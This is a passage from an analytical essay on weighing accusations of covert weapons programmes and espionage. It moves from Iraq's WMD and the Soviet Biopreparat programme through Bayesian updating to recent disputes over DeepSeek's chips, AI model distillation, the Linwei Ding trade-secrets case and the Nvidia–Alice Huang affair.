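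The invasion force found no such weapons. On 31 March 2005 the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed to study the failure, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments. The commission found no case in which political pressure had made analysts change a conclusion, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

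The analysts had also neglected a rival explanation for why Iraq obstructed inspectors and kept poor records. They took this behavior as a sign that it was hiding weapons, but Saddam Hussein had got rid of his stocks in the 1990s and wanted Iran to go on fearing that he had some.

### Programmes that outsiders missed

The same agencies had earlier made the opposite mistake about Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites, some of it with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped as wasteful. Foreign analysts considered the method obsolete, so they were not looking for it. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and UN inspectors later identified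 more than twenty. The WMD Commission thought the memory of this failure had made analysts readier to assume the worst in 2002.

Biopreparat was a much larger intelligence failure. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and over the next two years its leaders set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. It did make some medicines, but its institutes also secretly developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. It grew to employ roughly 30,000 people, a scale few Western analysts had imagined.

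On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government publicly voiced its suspicion in March 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which does cause anthrax, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could map where the victims had been on the day of the leak only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Their 1994 study showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

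Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow had falsely denied the programme. Iraq's denials in 2003 that it had weapons of mass destruction sounded much the same but were largely true, so a denial on its own is very weak evidence either way.

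### Did an American deception make things worse?

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, but many Soviet officials believed that the American programme continued in secret. In 2000 the historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief. According to his disputed account, the FBI used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was still developing germ weapons, and this may have helped persuade Soviet leaders to expand their own programme just as they were signing the treaty.

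A similar deception over chemical weapons is better documented. In the 1960s an American sergeant named Joseph Cassidy, posing as a traitor, gave Soviet intelligence thousands of pages on nerve gas, including false material about a weapon that American chemists had failed to make work. The Americans wanted Soviet scientists to waste years on it. This shows that American services were willing to run such operations, but not that they ran one about germ weapons or that it had the effect Garthoff described.

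The claim that deception drove the Soviet expansion is harder to believe. Moscow had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so it needed no American example to begin. Soviet biologists also had their own reasons to lobby for the expansion, because military money would pay for research in modern genetics, where their country had fallen behind. Historians have not found a Soviet document in which officials cite the American material as a reason. However, Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that he and his colleagues believed in a secret American programme, and that he changed his mind only after he toured American sites in December 1991. But Soviet officials already distrusted Washington without the FBI's deception. It may well have strengthened a belief they already held, but the claim that it tipped the decision is a guess.

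Even so, a state that plants false evidence of a weapon has little control over how its rival responds. The FBI could have hoped that Moscow would waste money, but it could not ensure that whatever Moscow spent the money on would fail.

### Choosing a starting point

These five cases can't show what percentage of accusations are true. They are famous because intelligence agencies got them wrong, and a proper rate would require a list of all the accusations that states have made, including the obscure ones. They do suggest that the starting probability depends heavily on the exact claim. In four of the five, the rival had something: a small reactor project, a handful of missiles, a germ-weapons complex, an unfinished bomb effort. Only Iraq in 2003 had almost nothing. But the rival didn't have a decisive capability in any of the five. A suspicion that a rival is hiding *some* AI work therefore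 deserves a fairly high starting probability, and a suspicion that it is about to win the contest in secret deserves a low one.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. If H is the claim and E is the evidence,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

To illustrate the rule with hypothetical figures, imagine 1,000 accusations that a rival has a particular covert programme, of which 50 are true, so the starting probability, or *prior*, is 5%. Now suppose an informant reports the programme in 60% of the cases where it exists and in 20% of those where it doesn't, which makes a report three times as likely if the accusation is true. That gives 30 reports of real programmes and 190 of programmes that don't exist. The probability that a given report is correct is 30 out of 220, or 14%.

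Odds make the arithmetic quicker. A 5% probability means odds of 1 to 19. An analyst updates the odds by multiplying the first number by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| Three reports that repeat one source | 3 to 19 | 14% |
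| One report, then a search that finds nothing | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report, then a search that finds something | 21 to 19 | 53% |

Three reports raise the estimate from "probably not" to "probably" if they are independent, but it stays at 14% if all three are copies of one report. Powell told the Security Council that he had four sources. His case would have been much weaker if he had counted only those that could support the story independently.

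The last two rows assume a search with a *detection probability* of 70%, meaning it finds seven in ten real programmes, and a *false alarm rate* of 10%, meaning it reports a programme in one in ten cases where none exists. The search misses 9 of the 30 real programmes and correctly finds nothing in 171 of the 190 cases where there is no programme. After a clean search, the chance that a programme exists is therefore 9 in 180, or 5%, the same as the starting estimate.

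A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence against an accusation if the searchers would probably have missed the programme. With a 20% chance of detection, it lowers the estimated probability that the programme exists only from 14% to 12%. An official told that satellite images show no secret data centre should first ask how small a data centre the images could have revealed.

The rule also implies that if finding something would make a claim more likely, finding nothing must make it less likely, at least slightly. People often overlook this. Before the Iraq war, some analysts treated both results as grounds for suspicion, because they took an empty site as proof of good hiding. No search can persuade someone who reasons this way to drop an accusation.

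The result depends heavily on the prior. The same report can raise the probability that an accusation is true from 1% to 3%, or from 20% to 43%. Nobody knows the true figures for a real accusation, so a result like "14%" looks more exact than it is. The calculation is still useful because it shows where analysts disagree. Two analysts may find that they agree about the prior but disagree about whether an informant would have told the same story even if the accusation were false, so they know they need to find out more about the informant.

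### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the AI industry with models that rivalled much more expensive American ones. It said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, and that it could not discuss them because of the export controls. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* recounts that Elon Musk replied "Obviously", though there was no evidence that DeepSeek had smuggled any.

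*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on 31 January by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips. It added that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100", because the Hopper family also includes the H800 and the weaker H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives the breakdown as 10,000 H100s from the grey market, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole family. On these figures, about a fifth of the 50,000 would have been contraband. The split is also an outside estimate, and in February a University of Virginia report, *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), called accounts of 50,000 Hopper purchases "unsubstantiated".

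Wang and DeepSeek could also both have been partly right, because a company can train one model on 2,000 chips while owning many more. DeepSeek's figure was for a single training run. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, the company reported 2,788,000 chip-hours, which 2,048 chips can supply in about 57 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, which DeepSeek said excluded earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

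Everyone in this argument had something to gain. Wang's company sold data to DeepSeek's American competitors, and Musk owned one of those competitors. DeepSeek looked more impressive the fewer chips it had used. Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling to China, told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

Later evidence left the dispute partly unresolved. In April 2025 the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* reported no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. Its researchers could not confirm the figure of 2,048 chips, but they calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved the reported efficiency on that hardware. In June American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the ban. In September the company published a paper in *Nature* on its R1 model. According to CTV News'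 *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the paper reported 80 hours of training on 512 H800s, and the company admitted for the first time that it also owned A100s, an older chip that had since come under the ban. The admission is weak evidence of a violation, because High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

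The accusation changed on 23 February 2026, when a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not ship to China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times and The Telegraph India both printed this story, under the title *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. It rests on that one unnamed official, who declined to say how the government knew. The claim gets stronger within the article. The opening says that the training "could represent" a violation of export controls, but by the middle a former White House official describes China's leading AI companies as "brazenly violating" them. China's foreign ministry said that it was not aware of the circumstances.

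Outsiders could at least test the official's claim. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a test in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model starts as a huge set of random numbers, which training then adjusts. How the chip lays out those numbers depends on how many processor cores it has, and some of the numbers survive training almost unchanged. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting seed and layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving numbers. DeepSeek's V3 matched the Hopper generation, and its V4 models of April 2026 matched Blackwell. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers he chose to check for V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100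 could not. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that someone used a Blackwell chip to create V4's starting numbers. It is weaker evidence that Blackwells did the rest of the training, since a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another. It is no evidence about Inner Mongolia, because the trace would be the same if DeepSeek had used chips remotely in Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells, as Mahadik notes in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (2026). *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a rival explanation from American officials, who feared in June 2026 that Chinese firms had used a gap in the rules to acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries.

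DePue's work has had little outside checking so far. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. Soha reports that as of mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, though the code is public and anyone with the hardware can try.

The claim about 50,000 H100s is still unproven. DePue's method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so its Hopper result for V3 doesn't favor either DeepSeek's account or Wang's. The wider suspicion that DeepSeek obtains chips Washington wants to keep from China looks much better founded than it did in early 2025.

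Neither claim involves a secret weapon. DePue estimates that training V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells. That is equivalent to about 5,000 or 6,000 H100s, far fewer than the 100,000 in the example of a hidden training run. DeepSeek then published the model for anyone to download.

A similar charge against another Chinese company turned out much the same way. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that in July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Four months later, DePue's test matched K3 to Blackwell. The match supports the claim about the chips, but not the claim that Moonshot broke the law to use them, and it has no bearing on distillation.

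### The Shenzhen machine

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) described something closer to a covert programme. It reported that Chinese scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, with help from engineers who had worked for Western companies. These machines print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. If China could make its own, Western governments would lose their strongest means of restricting its chip industry and some of their ability to estimate how many advanced chips it has.

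The details were more modest than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggested. According to Asia Times' summary of the report, the machine was completed in early 2025, filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. A laboratory that can make the light still has to focus it with extremely precise mirrors and then run the machine for months without faults. American officials who want tighter controls could use the story to argue that China is catching up, and Chinese officials could use it to argue that the controls have failed. Because both sides could benefit from the story, there is good reason to trace its sources carefully, but Reuters did not name them.

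A different rumour later became confused with this one. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised with ASML's executives the concern that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML firmly denied it, according to TechNews' *中方手上真的有 EUV？* (2026). *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes the rumour as an object of ridicule and considers the real story to be how little room Chinese chipmakers have with older equipment. Smuggling a machine and building one are separate claims, each with only its own evidence, and success at one would make the other less necessary. A reader who has heard both may wrongly feel that the evidence is mounting.

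Nothing published since has refuted the Reuters report, and its timetable has held up fairly well. In July 2026 China began producing its own version of an older kind of lithography machine, and Reuters, in Euronext's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, still described the EUV prototype as years from production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that by October China was openly promoting its EUV work. This publicity makes it more likely that a serious effort exists, but it isn't evidence of how good the machine is. Khrushchev's false boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages is a reason not to take China's claims at face value. The best reading so far is that the programme is real, that China hid it for a time, and that it is some years from giving anyone an advantage.

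### Who profits from the alarm

Some critics think American companies and officials make most of these accusations because frightening people about China helps them make money and win arguments. The best evidence for this is a May 2026 report by Taylor Lorenz in *Wired* about a campaign by Build American AI. This non-profit is linked to a political fund whose donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video, first to praise American AI and later to present China's as a danger. One sample script warned that China could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. Some influencers did not disclose who was paying them.

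Chinese state media quickly took up the story. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) connects the paid videos to American intelligence assessments, congressional hearings and government tests of Chinese models, and calls the pattern "threat inflation". This article and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* both rest on Lorenz's reporting, so neither independently confirms it. *Wired* documented a paid campaign, but People's Daily Online added the claim that the hearings and intelligence assessments belong to the same effort, and it offers little evidence for this beyond the similar wording.

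American critics make the charge too. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* argues that executives invoke China because AI itself is unpopular. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed the construction of AI data centres near them. It also quotes Kevin O'Leary, a businessman who wants to build a 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah over local opposition. He said on CNN that stopping data centre construction would let China lead and take over American democracy, which he plainly has an interest in people believing. The article also calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation", a much larger claim than its evidence supports.

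A motive to exaggerate makes an accusation less informative, but it doesn't make it false. The US Air Force gained from the claim of a missile gap, which was wrong, but American officials who distrusted arms control also gained from the charge that Sverdlovsk was a weapons accident, which was correct. If an official would accuse China of hiding a programme whether or not it had one, the accusation is equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule a prior of 5% stays at 5%. The accusation should lower the estimate only if the official is more likely to make it when it is false, and a motive to sound the alarm doesn't usually have that effect.

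The same discount applies to claims from Beijing. A Communist Party newspaper gains if its readers dismiss American accusations as advertising, and China's Ministry of State Security gains budget and authority from its warnings about foreign spies. The discount also applies to reassurances, since Nvidia earns more if Washington believes that few Nvidia chips are being diverted.

The *Wired* campaign is also less relevant to hidden programmes than it may seem. The script *Wired* quoted was about jobs and children's data, neither of which bears on whether DeepSeek used Blackwells. Evidence that doesn't depend on the accuser's honesty is more helpful there. The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 asked the public to take his government's word, whereas DePue published code that a sceptic in Hangzhou could run.

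## Judging whether a research body has been infiltrated

People use the word espionage for at least five activities. Each leaves different traces and gives the rival something different, so anyone examining a laboratory should first work out which one they suspect.

| Activity | Evidence that would show it | What the rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by an insider | logs of files going to private accounts or devices, and a hidden job with a competitor | whatever the thief could open, possibly including model weights |
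| Recruitment of staff | contact with an intelligence officer, plus instructions, payment or material handed over | a continuing source who can also report on plans and people |
| Concealed funding | a money trail from an intelligence service to a project under another sponsor's name | research on questions it chose, and contact with experts |
| Network intrusion | malicious software, stolen passwords, and servers that lead back to an operator | anything stored on the network, possibly including model weights |
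| Distillation through ordinary accounts | many linked accounts sending repetitive prompts in bulk | a partial imitation of the model |

Distillation isn't strictly infiltration, because the people doing it never get inside.

Lawful collaboration can show several of these signs, because knowledge also crosses a border when two universities write a joint paper or a doctoral student goes home. But the partners know who is paying and who employs whom, and the laboratory has agreed to share the work. Most exchange with China is of this kind. In a 2022 speech, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that having almost 150,000 Chinese students at British universities was "in almost all cases, good for them and good for us".

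An accusation of espionage usually combines two claims, that something left the laboratory and that a foreign state wanted or received it, and each needs its own evidence.

### Linwei Ding's files

Courts have most thoroughly tested the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a machine for training frontier models, but they did not include model weights.

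The evidence of theft was strong. According to the indictment, Ding pasted text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which kept Google from noticing at once. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that he did not tell Google about his ties to two Chinese technology companies, Rongshu and his own start-up, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his ID card to make it look as though he was at the office. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

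In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors also had to show that he knew or intended that his theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled before the trial that the law did not require them to prove the government had asked for the theft.

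Even so, on 20 August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. They depended on what Ding intended when he uploaded the files, and much of the evidence about the Chinese government dated from later. He did not apply to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China catch up in computing power, until late 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no trial evidence tying the people Ding worked with in China to the state. In an earlier order, which MLex covered in *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up.

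Ding's theft convictions stood. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than twelve months, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for Ding's conduct.

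Ding, a Google insider, took the company's secrets for a Chinese start-up, but nobody has proved that he did it for the Chinese state. He may still have meant to help the state, since the judge ruled only that the evidence could not establish this beyond a reasonable doubt. The Justice Department's announcement of the January verdict quotes an FBI official who said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government", so anyone who relies on it will repeat a claim that the judge later found unproven.

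### The institute behind the grants

On 30 September 2026 MI5 warned British universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund academic research that improves the ministry's technical ability to spy. More than 100 academics with links to British institutions had contributed to its projects. According to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, the topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside ordinary messages or pictures).

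MI5 did not accuse the academics of spying and said that many had dealt with the institute in good faith, because its links to the ministry were obscure. Some may not have known that the institute was involved. *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026), a guide for universities by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that CGTRI could be the ultimate funder of a Chinese project to which a British academic was contributing. The academic might have seen only the Chinese partner's name.

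The alert changed the academics' legal position. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to materially help a foreign intelligence service with its activities relating to Britain, if the person "knows or ought reasonably to know" that it is likely to help. Section 17 covers accepting a benefit from such a service. An academic who took CGTRI's money in August could plausibly say he had no idea who was behind it, but that would be much harder to argue after the alert.

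China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), which reproduces a Guardian report, says that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. MI5 published its conclusions without the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can't check that claim. China's embassy in London called the warning "entirely fabricated" and a "malicious slander".

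There is some reason to take MI5's word more seriously than an anonymous briefing, because the agency put its name to a specific claim about a specific institute and would look foolish if it were false. The British government was also trying to improve trade with Beijing at the time, and the alert made that harder. But a security service can sincerely believe something false, and the WMD Commission's report on Iraq describes many examples.

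It is less clear how much the ministry gained. If the academics published their results, it could have read them for free. The money would still have let it choose which problems British experts worked on, and perhaps see results early and ask questions. British universities employ roughly 240,000 academics, so 100 is about one in 2,400. A dean who responded to the alert by suspecting every colleague with a Chinese co-author would nearly always be wrong.

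### Sixteen million prompts

A company that wants to distil a rival's model opens accounts like any other customer and collects answers to train on. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The complaint is about companies that distil someone else's model against the owner's terms of use.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had sent its Claude models over 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American frontier models. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless.

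Anthropic is well placed to count prompts, because they arrive on its own servers. Identifying who sent them is harder, and Anthropic relied on network addresses, account details and information from other companies to do it. It has not published the raw logs. It also competes with the three companies and used the episode to argue for export controls. The White House memo may not be an independent source, since much of what the government knows about this traffic presumably comes from the companies that receive it. Even if both accounts are accurate, they don't show that the Chinese government ordered what the Chinese companies did.

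Distillation yields far less than stealing model weights. If each of the 16 million answers was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit), they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 900 times as many, so the answers could not have supplied most of what such a model learns. They could still have helped a good deal, because developers use fairly small sets of excellent examples late in training to teach skills such as programming, and Claude's answers would be useful for that.

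A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need to distil it. At one byte per number, a model with a trillion numbers takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief can run the model immediately and try to remove its safeguards. A distiller needs a reasonably good model to start with and the chips to train it further, and can learn only from abilities that the public version displays. This limit matters most for dangerous models. A rival cannot distil Claude Mythos through ordinary accounts if those accounts don't offer it. The owner can also notice distillation while it is happening and close the accounts, but can't recall copied weights. Kratsios concedes in his memo that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

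### The Nvidia affair

Recruitment is harder to prove than theft because it can happen in conversation, without any files going missing. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence had identified Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chips suspected of reaching China. The report also said that surveillance of her had picked up Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He later acknowledged an affair with her.

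American officials largely agree about what happened but disagree about what it means. The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, says that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the same ministry. AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the FBI assesses that the intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA sees no clear sign that she had sensitive national security information or passed any to China, but allows that new evidence could change this view. A classified memo from Marco Rubio,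 the Secretary of State and national security adviser, reportedly indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset.

According to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, intelligence officials told congressional staff on 24 November that there was no indication so far that the ministry had told Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang, or that she had given it anything of significant value. They thought the ministry may have been watching her and may have sought information from her after the affair began.

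The contacts should only modestly raise the estimated probability that she became an agent of the ministry, because a Chinese executive close to the head of Nvidia would probably have heard from it either way. Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked, and the CIA's analysis attributes her contact with the ministry to this requirement. Evidence of instructions or payments would raise the probability much more. Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang Had Ties to China’s Intelligence Network* reports that some officials see indications that she passed information on, and think this was a risk however trivial the information was. Others call the links circumstantial.

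The Justice Department's reassurance about Jensen Huang is also weaker than it sounds, because the department had not formally investigated him, according to The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, and President Trump used this to press for Huang's return. Blanche relied on investigations of two Nvidia customers suspected of smuggling chips, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer. Investigators tracing a customer's shipments could easily miss a leak from the chief executive, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that there was none. Blanche said on 12 November that the department had reached no conclusion about who Alice Huang "is or is not", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia is a ‘good corporate citizen’, says US Attorney General*.

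In early November, Nvidia's board said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and it opened an independent investigation. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, after the New York Times reported that he had also had an affair with a subordinate. On 17 November the chairman said the board did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him on 23 November, while its own investigation was still under way. CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reports that the board cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" and said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk.

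China denies the entire allegation. The Korea Times' *What we know — and what we don't* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman called it "unsubstantiated" and "nothing but smears".

On 3 December Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that his relationship with Alice Huang had lasted from late 2024 to about the end of 2025 or early 2026. He said he had given her no sensitive information about Nvidia and did not believe she was a spy. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that she had at one point asked him for an Nvidia job in China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified in private on 2 December, and lawmakers said he contradicted Jensen Huang. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Jensen Huang to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies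 to Senate committee* (2026). Reuters has been unable to reach Alice Huang, and prosecutors have announced no spying charge against her.

If she was an agent, her most useful intelligence might have been Nvidia's plans or early word of how Washington meant to change its export rules. But Megaspeed could have smuggled Nvidia's chips without an affair, and the shipping records would be just as incriminating if she had never met an intelligence officer. Many officials reportedly consider the smuggling the greater danger.

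### China's accusations against the NSA

China also makes detailed accusations, mostly about network intrusion. In September 2022, its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accused the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The university does aerospace and military research. The investigators said the intruders had used 41 hacking tools and that the NSA had taken more than 140 gigabytes of data from targets in China.

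The Chinese investigators based much of their case on the intruders' 41 hacking tools. They said 16 were identical to NSA tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017, and 23 were close variants. They also said the intruders worked American office hours and took American public holidays off.

Identical tools are fairly weak evidence, because anyone could use them after the leak. Close variants are stronger evidence, since they suggest someone who could modify the originals, though other skilled hackers might manage that too. Activity during office hours is easy to fake. Still, the accusation fits what outsiders know about the NSA. Gathering foreign military secrets is part of its job, and its former contractor Edward Snowden said in 2013 that it had hacked another Chinese university, Tsinghua. The American government did not publicly answer the technical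 claims. The intrusion is likely, but outsiders can't confirm it without examining the university's machines.

In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, which keeps China's official time. The ministry said the agency began in March 2022 by exploiting a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand that staff used, and then used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers. It said the agency attacked the network with 42 hacking tools between August 2023 and June 2024. The ministry claimed to have "irrefutable evidence", and a Chinese technical report linked some of the tools to the leaked collection. The American embassy in Beijing did not address the charge directly and replied with accusations of Chinese hacking.

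The ministry also claimed that the intruders were preparing to disrupt the time signal, which power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on. This claim needs more evidence than the claim of a break-in, because an intruder would start in much the same way whether they wanted to read the staff's messages or disrupt the signal.

Western accusations of hacking deserve the same questions. *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, names three Chinese companies and lists agencies from twelve other countries that joined in the warning. Many of these thirteen countries share intelligence, so some may have accepted a partner's findings instead of confirming them independently. The accompanying technical advisory is more persuasive because it gives network owners signs of intrusion to look for in their own records.

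China also reports insiders who sell secrets. In March 2025 the ministry announced that a court had sentenced a former research institute engineer, identified only as Liu, to death for selling classified material to a foreign spy agency. It named neither the institute nor the country. The CIA certainly wants such sources, since it published videos in Mandarin that same year inviting Chinese officials to get in touch. But Liu's conviction is weaker evidence than Ding's, because nobody outside the Chinese system can examine the case, whereas outsiders could follow Ding's trial and read why the judge threw out half the verdict.

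### One real spy and two failed cases

Klaus Fuchs is a proven case of penetration. He was a German Communist who fled to Britain in 1933, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Moscow. From 1944 he worked at Los Alamos. In 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied it. Historians often estimate that he saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

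Background checks failed to stop Fuchs. MI5 had known since 1934 of a German report that he was a Communist, but it cleared him for secret work several times. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949, when they read part of a 1944 Soviet message that drew on a secret paper he had written about separating uranium. MI5 did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court, so it sent an interrogator, William Skardon, to talk to him. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a judge sentenced him to fourteen years.

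The investigation of Wen Ho Lee also started from a leaked secret. In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document containing classified details of the W88, an American nuclear warhead. The Department of Energy looked for the source and settled on Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. It was wrong to concentrate on that laboratory, because the same details had gone to hundreds of addresses in government departments, the armed forces and private companies. The FBI accepted the department's conclusion and spent years pursuing Lee.

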